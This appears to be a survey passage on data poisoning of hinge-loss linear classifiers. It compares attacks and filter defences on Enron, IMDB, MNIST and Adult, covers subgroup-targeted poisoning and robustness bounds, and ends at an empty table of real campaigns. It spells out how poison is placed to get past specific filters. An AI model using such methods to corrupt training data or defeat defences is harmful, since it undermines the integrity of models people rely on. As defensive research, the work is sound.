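The extra rule deals with the problem from the one-feature example, where poison counted towards the minimax loss although the learner never fitted it. Such poison does no damage and is easy for the loss filter to find. The original algorithm raised the error rate on the Enron emails to only 10% against that filter, even with better rounding of word counts.

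The table shows error rates at ε = 3%. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately, and each rate is for whichever filter worked best against the attack. The clean error rates were 3% on Enron and 12% on IMDB.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

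The influence attack did less harm on the image datasets, as the certificates had suggested. It raised the error rate on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7.

The sphere filter was essential because it keeps the features bounded. The slab filter reduced the error rate by a few percentage points on every dataset. The loss filter did the same on Enron, where rounding sometimes gave a poisoned email an unexpectedly high loss. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters had almost no effect.

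Koh and colleagues also changed the defender's training method or replaced its hinge loss with logistic loss, without telling the attacker. The attacks still got past every filter except the loss filter, which then prevented much of the damage. An attacker who is unsure of the defender's model can compensate by choosing poison with an even lower loss, but Koh and colleagues did not measure how much less damage this would do.

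### Later tests of these filters

Suya and colleagues repeated the test of the sphere and slab filters together. On Enron with a 3% budget, the best attack reached an error rate of 34.8% without the filters and 28.8% with them. On MNIST-1-7 with a 10% budget, the filters cut the increase in error from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0. The filters also removed useful data. With no attack, they doubled the error rate on MNIST-1-7 from 1.2% to 2.4%, so they are only worth using there if an attack is reasonably likely.

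They also computed the same kind of upper bound for learners without filters. At ε = 3% it was 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best known attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. Suya and colleagues suspect that the true maximum is well below the bounds, because the bounds assume an attacker who maximises hinge loss, which can be much higher than the error rate.

The sphere and slab filters work well on handwritten digits but fail on IMDB film reviews. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) cites the IMDB failure to reject them as not viable, which is too sweeping for classification. But a defender who hasn't tested the filters on data like their own has no reason to expect them to work as they do on the digits rather than fail as they do on the reviews.

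*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) filters on gradients instead of positions. It trains a classifier, computes each training point's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the points that stand out most in that direction, retrains and repeats. Placing poison in tight clumps helps the attacker against a nearest-neighbour filter but is a disadvantage against *Sever*, because many identical gradients are easy to detect.

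In tests on Enron with attacks from Koh and colleagues' algorithm, the gradient filter kept the error rate to at most 7.3% at ε = 1%. Against each of the simpler filters, at least one attack raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5%. At ε = 3%, six of 48 attacks did much better against the gradient filter, and the worst raised the error rate to 13.5%. Some poisoned points were classified correctly at first, so their gradients were zero and the filter couldn't detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error rate to 7.4% or less for all six attacks. These results are encouraging, but Koh and colleagues' attacks were designed to pass other filters. An attack designed to pass the gradient filter might do more harm, and the history of the sphere and slab filters is a reason to expect that.

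The other way to improve a filter is to estimate the centres from data the attacker can't touch, which brings it closer to the oracle. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies this for learners that update their weights one point at a time. With sphere and slab filters fitted to clean data, under some conditions no number of poisoned points will produce the attacker's target model. Under others, the attacker can get as close to that model as they like, and the number of points needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

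Verified data can be expensive, though. According to *SAGE* (2026), which concerns image models, existing defences of this kind use anything from 100 verified examples to 20% of the training set. For one defence that uses 20%, accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the share shrinks towards 0.5%. Filters that don't use verified data tend to discard a lot of clean data to catch the poison. Koh and colleagues add that an attacker may also be able to poison the verified data.

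### Why the certificate says little about small groups

Steinhardt and colleagues intended their bounds for comparing defences at the design stage. Computing one requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. The bounds also cover only the average loss on the clean distribution, so they limit the harm from an indiscriminate attack but not necessarily from one aimed at a subpopulation.

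Suppose the average hinge loss is at most B, and a group makes up a share q of the clean data. Everyone else's loss is at least zero, so the group's average loss can be as high as

B/q.

For B = 0.1 and q = 4%, the bound on the group's average hinge loss, B/q, is 2.5. A classifier can get every member of the group wrong with an average hinge loss of 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing about the group's error rate. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% for this group, B would have to be 0.004 or less. The 7% limit for MNIST-1-7 gives no guarantee for any group that makes up less than 7% of the images.

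Example B shows that this can happen: the attack stayed well within a limit of 0.1, but the classifier got the whole group wrong.

More clean data or a better θ can't reduce the bound to zero. In the ball case, the bound includes the term ε(1 + R‖θ‖), so it is always at least ε. It therefore gives no guarantee for any group whose share of the data is smaller than the attacker's budget ε, however well separated the classes are.

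A certificate for one group would need a different derivation. The existing derivation reaches minimax loss because the total training loss, which the learner minimises, is an upper bound on what the attacker wants to maximise. When the attacker targets a small group, the group's loss is only a small part of that total, and a direct calculation leads back to the two-level problem. The min-max attack has the same restriction because it uses training loss in place of test loss. But the influence and KKT attacks work for any test set, so an attacker can aim them at a group without changing the method.

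## Why do some datasets resist poisoning?

Handwritten-digit datasets resist poisoning better than email datasets, and the gap is just as wide when the learner has no filter, so filters can't be the whole reason. In their 2023 paper on which distributions resist poisoning, Suya and colleagues measure this gap and look for its causes in the data.

With a poisoning budget of 3%, they attacked linear support vector machines using the influence, KKT and min-max attacks from the last section and the model-targeted attack from the section before it. For the three attacks that need a target model, they tried targets with error rates from 5% to 70% and kept the best result. The four attacks usually did about equally well on any one dataset, but the damage differed more than tenfold between datasets.

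| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

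Adult is the census data used earlier to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the clean decision boundary. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability, since Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error but the largest rise in error, while Adult has the highest clean error and a small rise. Results for logistic regression were similar, with rises between 1.8 and 33.1 points.

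### Separation, spread and size

The last two columns are computed from the weights θ꜀ of the clean classifier. The weighted sum ⟨θ꜀, x⟩ maps each point to a single number, and three quantities describe how these numbers are distributed.

- Separation is the distance between the average for the positive class and the average for the negative class.
- Spread is the standard deviation within the classes, computed from the average of their variances, weighted by class size.
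- Size is the highest value of ⟨θ꜀, x⟩ in the feasible set minus the lowest. For a ball of radius R it is 2R‖θ꜀‖, and for features between 0 and 1 it is ‖θ꜀‖₁.

Doubling the weights doubles all three measurements without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare ratios. On MNIST 1–7, the feasible set is about four times as wide as the gap between the class averages. On Enron, it is about a hundred times as wide, even though the researchers limited each word count to the range found in the data.

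The two ratios correlate well with the damage, but the table's seven rows come from only four independent sources, since three are pairs of digits from one collection and two are versions of Enron. The ratios also tend to rise and fall together, so their effects can't be separated with this data.

Adult's position depends on how the ratios are computed. Suya and colleagues used only the test points that the clean classifier gets right, because the rise in error counts only new mistakes. On all test points, Adult's separation over spread is 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although its error rises only a tenth as much. Leaving out the mistakes makes sense, but it also pushes the class averages apart and reduces the spread, which inflates the ratio for a dataset with many mistakes. Separation over size is less affected, at 0.18 for Adult on all test points.

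The Dogfish figure is uncertain for another reason. The attacker could see the test images, and at ε = 3% the error rate reached 31.8% on those images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. Suya and colleagues considered both sets, but on the test images alone, Dogfish would look about as vulnerable as Enron.

### An exact answer for two bell curves

Suya and colleagues work out the best possible attack exactly for one simple case. The data have one feature and two equally common classes, each normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Poisoned points must lie between −u and u. The learner minimises hinge loss without a penalty and can choose any constant term b, but its weight w must be +1 or −1. This means it can only slide the decision boundary or swap the two sides.

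Suppose the positive class lies to the right, so the clean classifier has w = +1. The attacker needs only two locations, −u with the label +1 and u with the label −1. Any poisoned point with a positive loss pulls b in one direction or the other with a strength of exactly 1, however far out it is. Only the net pull affects the boundary, and some split between the two locations can match the net pull of any other poison. The attacker can therefore move all the poison to these locations without shifting the boundary or lowering the poison's loss under w = +1. If the learner swaps to w = −1, poison at both locations has zero loss, provided the midpoint between the classes is at least 1 from each end of the range. No other placement therefore makes the swap reduce the poison's loss by more.

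Koh and colleagues' theorem about two locations applies to general datasets but allows fractional copies of points. Moreira Costa and colleagues point out that it doesn't justify using two locations when the attacker has a fixed whole number of points in each class. The Gaussian result avoids this problem because its poison is a distribution, which the attacker can split in any proportion.

The classifier's direction flips if, for some split, the lowest total loss with w = +1 is at least as high as the lowest clean loss with w = −1. For classes centred at −m and m, an even split works best and the condition is

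ε(1 + u) ≥ (clean loss with w = −1) − (clean loss with w = +1), both at b = 0.

If the condition fails, the best attack puts all the poison at one location and slides the boundary as far as it will go. The formulas give these results for σ = 1 and u = 20:

| Distance between centres | Clean error | Highest error at ε = 3% | Budget that flips the direction | Error after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
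| 2 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 7.7% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 13.9% | 97.7% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 19.0% | 99.9% |

Greater separation makes a flip harder and lowers the error at 3% poisoning. But it doesn't always reduce the rise in error, which is what the comparison of datasets measures. Here the rise, computed before rounding, grows from 0.07 to 0.18 points as separation increases, because well-separated classes have fewer examples near the margin to hold the boundary in place.

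Fixing the weight at +1 or −1 also hides most of the effect of u, because u then affects only whether a flip is possible. A learner with a free weight can shrink it towards zero instead. By the argument in the third section, poison split evenly between the two locations then reverses the predictions at ε = m/u, or 5%, 10% and 15% for the three rows. Suya and colleagues have no theorem for free weights, but in their simulations the error rose gradually with u once u was large enough, and faster when the classes overlapped more. Extreme poison made the learner shrink its weight, which brought the clean points' weighted sums closer together, so a small shift in b caused more mistakes.

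### A bound for any distribution

For general data, Suya and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error rate after any attack within the budget. With hinge loss and no penalty, it is

error rate ≤ (clean hinge loss of the clean classifier) + ε(1 + size).

The proof follows the minimax argument from the last section, with the clean classifier in place of the best θ. The poisoned classifier minimises the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the poison, and its error rate is at most this total. The clean classifier's total is at least as large. If the clean classifier's decision boundary passes through the feasible set, its loss on any allowed point is at most 1 + size.

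The first term depends on how far apart the classes are and how spread out each one is, since well-separated, compact classes usually have a low hinge loss. The second term depends on the attacker's budget and the size of the feasible set.

The bound is loose even in easy cases. Suppose clean points have yx = 0.5, the feature can range from −1 to 1, and the clean classifier has w = 2. The clean loss is zero and the size is 4, so the bound at ε = 3% is 15%. The version in the last section gives 9%, but the true error is zero. The theorem helps explain why the three quantities matter, but we can't use it to predict how much damage an attack will do.

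### Changing the data and the feasible set

If a large feasible set makes a dataset vulnerable, shrinking the set with the sphere and slab filters should help. On Enron, these filters cut the poisoned error from 34.8% to 28.8%, while separation over size rose from 0.01 to 0.11 and separation over spread stayed at 1.18. But 0.11 is higher than the ratio for unfiltered Dogfish, and poisoning still raised Enron's error by 25.6 points. Size alone therefore can't explain Enron's vulnerability, and its heavily overlapping classes are the obvious other possible cause.

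An experiment on MNIST 1–7 better isolates the effect of size. Suya and colleagues let the attacker use pixel values from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1, which produces impossible images but leaves the clean data and the clean classifier unchanged.

| Highest pixel value c | Separation / size | Rise in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

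Only the feasible set changed, so on this dataset at least, its size does affect how much damage these attacks do.

Separation is harder to isolate. Suya and colleagues replaced the digits farthest from the boundary with repeated copies of those nearest to it. With ten copies, separation over spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the attack's effect grew from 2.4 to 8.1 points, while the clean error stayed near 1%. But separation over size also fell, to 0.12. In the pixel experiment, the same ratio went with a rise of only 3.6 points, which suggests that the lower separation caused much of the remaining damage.

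Better features can improve both ratios. In the experiment with trucks and ships from the third section, Suya and colleagues took features from a small network and from a larger one at several stages of its training. As the features improved, poisoning raised the error less, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with that rise. But the pretraining data for those networks included trucks and ships. When Suya and colleagues left both classes out, the correlations were −0.66 for separation over spread and −0.90 for separation over size. The exact values mean little with so few networks. The benefit also depends on the feature extractor not being poisoned.

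The ratios also stop predicting resistance to poisoning when the learners differ too much. Suya and colleagues computed them on the internal features of two neural networks, a small one for MNIST and a much deeper one for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 had the higher ratios (6.36 and 0.24, against 4.58 and 0.10), which should indicate more resistance, but poisoning raised error by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 points on MNIST.

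### Why some groups are easier to attack

An average over a dataset can hide large differences between the people or objects in it. Rose and colleagues studied this using 1,430 artificial datasets with two features, varying the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the negative points in each cluster. In the Adult dataset, they formed 4,338 groups of lower earners from combinations of up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex.

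The attacker only had to make the classifier mislabel half of a group, because in earlier runs that required 100%, a few outliers often determined how much poison an attack needed. Rose and colleagues excluded groups that the clean classifier already got at least half wrong, which left 12,317 artificial groups and 2,736 in Adult. For each group, they tried several target models with the model-targeted attack, reused the resulting classifiers as new targets, and then tried the KKT attack, which never found the smallest poisoned set.

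When the classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest of the four illustrated groups took 70 poisoned points for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. When the classes were well separated, groups were harder to attack on average, but the difficulty varied far more between them, hence the range from 5% to 36% quoted in the second section. A dataset that resists indiscriminate poisoning can therefore still contain groups that are easy to attack.

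The best predictor of an attack's difficulty was how much worse the target model fits the clean data than the clean classifier does. A group is easy to attack if some classifier gets it wrong but still fits everyone else well. In *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an earlier interactive article by Rose and colleagues, a group on the edge of its class was easy to attack because the boundary could tilt to cut it off. Attacking a group in the middle took more than 800 poisoned points because the boundary had to move across its neighbours too. The clean classifier's accuracy and hinge loss on the group, like the group's size, didn't predict much by themselves, because they don't describe the neighbours.

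This correlation is partly due to the attack that Rose and colleagues used. The loss difference appears in that attack's convergence guarantee, so we would expect the attack to need more points when the difference is large. But the difference also appears in the minimum number of points that any attack needs to produce a given target model, so the choice of attack doesn't fully explain the correlation.

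Descriptions of the groups were less reliable predictors. In Adult, the attack needed 1,490 poisoned points to make the classifier get half of the never-married low earners wrong, but 281 for divorced craft and repair workers. Among some groups of similar size, attacks were easier when more people with the same attributes earned over $50,000, since those people's data already pull the classifier towards the attacker's answer. Yet the required budget varied widely between groups with a similar share of high earners. Among women in clerical jobs, the attacker needed a budget of 7% for those listed as "not in family" and 2% for those listed as "unmarried", although the clean classifier got both groups entirely right.

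Individual inputs to neural networks also vary in how easily they can be poisoned. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 pictures of planes, trying to make the model assign each one to nine other classes with 1% poison. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. One useful predictor of success was how far the clean model's weights had to move in a single gradient step before the model mislabelled the picture.

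### The best known attack may not be the best possible

The failure of four attacks doesn't prove that a dataset is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best possible attack never gets weaker as the budget grows, because the attacker can choose extra points that match the mixture of clean and poisoned data already in the training set, which leaves the classifier unchanged. On Enron, several of the attacks did less damage with more poison, so they can't have been optimal.

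Judging by the lower bounds in their 2020 paper on model-targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues' attack was nearly optimal on Adult, but they think a more efficient one probably exists for MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish. Still, with a 10% poisoning budget, current attacks raise the error on MNIST 1–7 by only 7.7 points. Even if an attack did the same damage with a third of the poison, MNIST 1–7 would still be far more robust than Enron. A better choice of target model could change that, and Rose and colleagues also expect larger gains from better targets than from better ways of reaching them.

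*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that doesn't depend on the attack. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify a given input correctly, the conjecture is that no defence trained on N samples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones on that input, up to a constant factor. If n is 100 and N is 10,000, the limit is on the order of 100.

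Suya and colleagues think the conjecture overstates the danger from indiscriminate attacks that only add points, because it also covers attackers who remove or change data. It also treats each test input separately, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to damage many inputs with the same poison. The value of n doesn't depend on how far out the attacker can place points, although this mattered in the pixel experiment. The conjecture is hard to apply to a particular dataset because n is usually unknown.

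Exact answers are available only for small problems. For label flips that change one prediction, Gupta and colleagues split the training set into small parts, find the fewest flips for each part and add the results. The total can't exceed the true minimum, because any set of flips that works on the whole dataset also works on every part.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) go further by putting the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test into a single optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. They use hinge loss because a solver can represent it exactly with on/off variables. The result holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the training data, and so far they have obtained exact answers only for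 small linear models.

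## How much corruption can hinge-loss training provably survive?

Sosnin and colleagues find the worst attack exactly, but only for one small training set at a time. Learning theorists instead fix a family of clean distributions and ask how high the corruption rate η can go before some attack defeats the learner on one of them. Their usual model is malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985 and Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed in a 1993 paper. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the attacker supplies it, with any features and any label, knowing the learner's algorithm and every example the learner has seen so far. In a stronger version, the attacker sees the whole clean training set before replacing a share η of it. The learner succeeds if its error rate on new clean data is at most a target β.

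Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, cites Kearns and Li's limit: if the clean data can have any distribution, no learner can reliably reach an error rate of β once the corruption rate η is β/(1 + β). The budget ε = η/(1 − η) then equals β, so on some distributions, an attacker with 30 points for every 1,000 clean ones can stop any learner from reliably getting below 3% error. Hinge-loss training can fail at corruption rates well below this limit.

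### Without a margin

One distant point can reverse every prediction, so the theorems in this section limit the length of the feature vectors, usually to ‖x‖ ≤ 1. This limit isn't enough if clean points can lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, because their influence on the weights can then be arbitrarily weak. Talwar reports a general result by Ben-David and colleagues from 2012 that, without a margin, any convex loss can fail badly at a small corruption rate.

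Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, found that hinge-loss training can fail under much weaker noise. Their attacker can't insert or move points, and can only choose the probability, up to η, that the label at each location flips. The clean points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and the correct boundary is a line through its centre.

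1. Draw a rival line through the centre, at a small angle α to the correct one. The two lines disagree only on two thin wedges.
2. Flip labels with probability η in the wedges, and also at every other point that is closer to the rival line than to the correct one.
3. Leave the remaining labels alone.

Without noise, both lines would have the same hinge loss outside the wedges, by symmetry. But the loss on a mislabelled point grows with its distance from the boundary, and the mislabelled points outside the wedges are closer to the rival line. This lowers the rival's loss relative to the correct line's by an amount proportional to ηα. The rival also misclassifies clean points in the wedges, but they are few and all close to the boundary, so they add only about α² to its loss. However small η is, the rival has a lower total loss than the correct line when α is small enough. More data doesn't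 help, because the learner converges on a wrong line.

The damage can be slight, though. If the learner's weight vector can't be longer than 1, every point in the disc is inside the margin, and minimising hinge loss amounts to averaging the vectors yx. For a very similar noise pattern, Awasthi and colleagues calculate that averaging tilts the line by arctan(η/(1 − η)). At η = 1% the tilt is 0.6 degrees, which misclassifies 0.3% of clean points. Their remedy is to minimise hinge loss repeatedly on narrower and narrower bands around the current boundary. They prove that this reaches any desired accuracy on evenly spread data, but only for flip probabilities below about two in a million.

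### A margin on its own

Now suppose the clean data have a margin γ, meaning that some weight vector θ* of length 1 gives y⟨θ*, x⟩ ≥ γ for every clean point. As Talwar and Shen both report, Long and Servedio proved in 2011 that a learner minimising a convex loss can still tolerate a corruption rate of at most order βγ on worst-case data. For a target error β of 1% and a margin of 0.1, that is about 0.1%, apart from constants. Hinge loss achieves this order, so no other convex loss does much better in the worst case. Long and Servedio's algorithm, which is not subject to this limit, tolerates a rate higher by only a factor of √log(1/γ).

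The factor β arises in Example B because the attacker only has to outweigh one small, isolated group. In general, an attacker who wants an error rate of β can look for an isolated group that makes up a fraction β of the data, and that group's pull may be as weak as βγ.

### Data without isolated points

Talwar removes the factor β by assuming that few clean points are isolated. For any direction u, each clean point (x, y) has a value y⟨u, x⟩. Talwar assumes that, for every u, all but a share β of the clean points have at least a share ρ of the clean training data within τ of their own value. These neighbours lie in a thin slab, so Talwar calls this the dense pancake condition.

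The learner minimises total hinge loss over weight vectors no longer than 1/γ. To measure the poison's strength, take every subset of the poisoned points, add up the vectors yx in it, and let S be the length of the longest sum. If τ is at most γ/2 and there are n training samples in total, the trained classifier has an error rate of at most β on clean data whenever

(1 − η) ρ √(γ² − τ²) n > S.

The proof is an argument about balance.

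1. Suppose the classifier gets a clean point wrong. The points in its slab are then either wrong too or only just right. Because the weights are no longer than 1/γ, these points have y⟨θ̂, x⟩ of at most 1/2, so they are inside the margin and pull with full force.
2. Measured along θ*, each of them pulls with a strength of at least γ. No clean point pulls the other way, since θ* classifies them all correctly. The total clean pull is therefore at least (1 − η)ργn.
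3. At the optimum, all the pulls cancel, so the poison has to pull just as hard in the opposite direction. Its pull can't exceed S.
4. If S is too small, the pulls can't cancel, so the classifier must have got the point right.

When the weights reach their maximum length, only the components of the pulls at right angles to θ̂ have to cancel. The neighbours' pull in the relevant direction is then at least √(γ² − τ²), so this term replaces γ in the condition.

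In Example B, the clean points have a margin of 0.35, because a single vector has to separate both the majority and the group. Each member of the group has only the other members for neighbours, so if the guarantee has to cover everyone, the condition holds up to η = 1.4%. That is fairly close to the true threshold for this learner, which is 2%. If the guarantee can exclude the group, ρ is the majority's share instead and the condition holds up to about 25%, but the theorem then allows the classifier to misclassify the whole group.

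The proof does not require a low loss. Clean points can have a large hinge loss and still be classified correctly, as in Example A between η = 20% and 33%. The numerical certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues instead bound the loss and infer a bound on errors from it.

### Arbitrary points and flipped labels

How much poison the learner can tolerate now depends on S. An attacker who can insert anything in the unit ball puts all the poison in one place. The vectors all point the same way, S equals ηn, and the condition becomes

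ε < ρ √(γ² − τ²).

With γ = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and ρ = 50%, the learner tolerates a budget of about 4.3%. The tolerated budget is of order γ, like the one-feature threshold m/(m + R), and no longer shrinks as the target error does.

Flipping labels is a much weaker attack. The attacker has to use the features of real samples, and in many dimensions these point in different directions. If the data are spread evenly over d dimensions, a typical feature vector of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, or 0.036 for 784 features. Talwar shows that S is then about ηn/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the attacker chooses which labels to flip. If the margin is also of order 1/√d, with a large enough constant, the dimension cancels from the condition. The learner can then tolerate a constant fraction of flipped labels, and its error rate on clean data can be far below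 that fraction.

This result needs more assumptions. The clean data must come from a small number of clusters with log-concave distributions, which include Gaussian and exponential distributions. The cluster centres also can't be far from the origin compared with the margin. Otherwise, the flipped points have a common component that doesn't cancel, and the tolerated share becomes smaller, in proportion to γ divided by the centres' distance from the origin. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 have this problem unless the learner centres them first.

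The required margin is also larger than "order 1/√d" suggests. Talwar's formula for Gaussian data gives a slab half-width of 2√(2 ln(1/β)) standard deviations, and the margin must be at least twice that. For a 1% error rate, every clean point must be at least 12 standard deviations from the boundary. A better-chosen slab would lower this figure, but not to one or two standard deviations.

### Reweighting the samples

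Shen asks whether a learner can also tolerate a constant share of arbitrary points. Poisoned points do the most harm when they all lie in the same direction, but this gives the data unusually high variance in that direction, which the learner can check for. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Discard samples with very long feature vectors.
2. Give each remaining sample an importance between 0 and 1. In every direction u, the weighted average of ⟨u, x⟩² must stay below a limit σ², and the importances must add up to nearly the number of samples.
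3. Minimise the hinge loss with these importances, again over weight vectors no longer than 1/γ.

The learner doesn't need to know which points are poisoned. Poison that looks like clean data may keep its full importance, but it is no more aligned than clean data, so it does about as much harm as flipped labels. For any other poison, step 2 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit the remaining pull to about σ√η per sample, up to a constant. Both σ and the margin are of order 1/√d, so the dimension cancels again.

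Shen thereby obtains the first efficient algorithm that tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise under these assumptions, but the constant is 2⁻³², or one sample in 4.3 billion. For 784 features, a 1% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 7 trillion training samples, of which around 1,700 could be poisoned. It also requires a margin of about 85 times the largest standard deviation it allows within a cluster. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, which are also partly due to the theorem allowing up to 64 clusters. With two clusters, the last inequality in the proof would permit a noise rate of 2⁻¹⁸, or about four samples in a million, which is still too low to cover any attack in the previous sections.

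### What low-order checks can't see

Careless constants explain only part of the limitation. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces another part to the check in step 2, which uses only second moments (the averages of squared projections).

Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and the attacker places a fraction η = 1/10,000 of the samples at a distance of 100. This adds 100²/10,000 = 1 to the average square, which is no more than the clean data contribute, so a filter that has to leave some slack will let it through. The average fourth power rises by 100⁴/10,000 = 10,000, compared with 3 for a bell curve, so a fourth-order check would detect the poison. Averaged over all samples, the poison's pull is 100/10,000 = 0.01, or √η, a hundred times its pull at a distance of 1.

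Li builds a dataset in which some genuine clusters lie in the same distant places as the poison. On this dataset, a filter that checks only second moments and ignores labels can't, on average, reduce the poison's pull below order √η. The square root in Shen's analysis is therefore unavoidable for such filters, and it makes the tolerated rate proportional to the square of an already small number. The particular value 2⁻³² isn't necessary. When the remaining pull is large, this kind of proof can't rule out classifier mistakes, but that doesn't prove the classifier makes any.

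Checking moments up to order 2t reduces the poison's pull to order η^(1 − 1/(2t)), times a factor that grows with t. By Li's formula, the tolerated rate is then proportional to (c/t)^(2t/(2t − 1)), where c combines the margin, the density ρ and the spread of the data. The table uses c = 1% and a proportionality constant of 1. The last column gives the number of rows in the square matrix that the filter optimises over.

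| Highest moment checked | Tolerated corruption rate | Matrix rows for 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.010% | 784 |
| 4th | 0.086% | 307,720 |
| 6th | 0.107% | 81 million |
| 8th | 0.106% | 16 billion |

In this example, most of the gain comes from the fourth moment, and after the sixth the growing factor cancels any further benefit. The formula never allows a rate above ρ/4, so higher moments can't bring the tolerance close to one half. Even the fourth-order filter would be hard to run on small images.

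The higher-order guarantee requires clean data with moderate higher moments, and Li states a limit on these moments that doesn't depend on the number of clusters. But two rare, distant clusters are enough to exceed that limit. Li's dataset contains such a pair, with twice as many genuine distant points as poisoned ones. A fourth-order filter can meet its limit there only by discarding most of those genuine points too. The guarantee is more reliable for data with a few clusters of similar size.

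Li also examines why the margin required by Shen's theorem grows with log(1/β). This dependence is odd because reducing the number of errors then requires better-separated data, which the learner can't arrange. To prove that a point far out in the tail has enough neighbours, a method that uses only moments must rule out every distribution that has the same moments but no data near that point. Low-order moments aren't enough to do this. For example, a distribution with half its points at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve, but no points near 2. Li proves that such a method needs either a margin that grows as β shrinks or moments of an order proportional to log(1/β), with a running time that grows accordingly.

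This result doesn't cover every learner. Shen's proof assumes log-concave clusters and doesn't have to infer the neighbours from moments, so a different analysis might remove the dependence. Shen suggests running the algorithm repeatedly on narrowing bands, similar to Awasthi and colleagues' remedy. Li leaves open whether that would work.

### A floor for every learner

Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove all errors either. Li proves that on some data with a margin, no learner can guarantee an average error rate below

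η/(2(1 − η)),

which is half the budget, ε/2. At η = 10% it is 5.6%.

The proof uses two possible worlds. In both, most clean points are in a large ball and a share η/(1 − η) are in a small one. The correct classifiers in the two worlds agree on the large ball but give the small one opposite labels. Clean points from the small ball make up a share η of the training set, and the attacker adds an equal number of points there with the opposite label. In both worlds, half the labels in the small ball are now +1 and half are −1, so the training data look the same. Whatever the learner predicts for a point in the small ball is wrong in one of the two worlds. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least the small ball's share of clean points, and the higher one is at least half of that.

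Kearns and Li's limit is twice Li's floor because it applies to learners that must succeed with high probability, while Li's floor applies to the average error. Li also cites a 2026 result by Guy Blanc, in which a randomized learner reaches that floor on any distribution, so no higher floor can hold in general.

Talwar's guarantee of error rates far below η is consistent with this, because the small ball is an isolated group about as large as the attacker's budget, and the dense pancake condition rules out such a group unless the guarantee excludes it. For log-concave clusters of equal size with a margin, Li shows that two worlds can be confused in this way only if there are at least about 1/η clusters, so the attack isn't available at a small η when there are only a few large clusters.

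### Which errors the guarantees count

All these theorems concern the error rate on new clean data, so they describe indiscriminate attacks. As with the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues, the average error can be low even when the error on a small group is high.

Talwar's proof is more useful than the theorem for analysing attacks on a chosen target, because it deals with one point at a time. Any clean point that respects the margin and has enough clean neighbours is safe, whatever the attacker's target. The neighbours only need to be close in the direction of the trained weights, which Talwar notes is easier to check on a clean validation set than the condition for all directions. A defender could run this check separately for each group, but would still need a limit on the amount of poison and a reliable estimate of the margin.

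Real data may not have a margin. Talwar allows for some clean points that violate it by counting them as poison. But on the Adult census data, a linear classifier trained on clean data gets 21.5% of cases wrong, and those cases could use up the tolerance before the attacker inserts anything. Word counts are mostly zero with a few large values, so they don't resemble the log-concave clusters that the results on flipped labels and reweighting assume.

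The training set also has to be large compared with the number of features, or the sample may have gaps that the distribution doesn't have. Talwar's sufficient condition requires about 100,000 clean samples for 2,048 features, a density of 50% and an extra 0.1 of slab half-width to allow for sampling. Dogfish has 2,048 features but only 1,800 training images.

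## How do real poisoning campaigns differ from the model?

In the attacks described so far, researchers poisoned classifiers they had trained themselves. Other people also try to corrupt training data, but outsiders can rarely tell what a model learned as a result. The table lists six campaigns since 2016.

| Campaign | Material inserted | Apparent aim | Known change to a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
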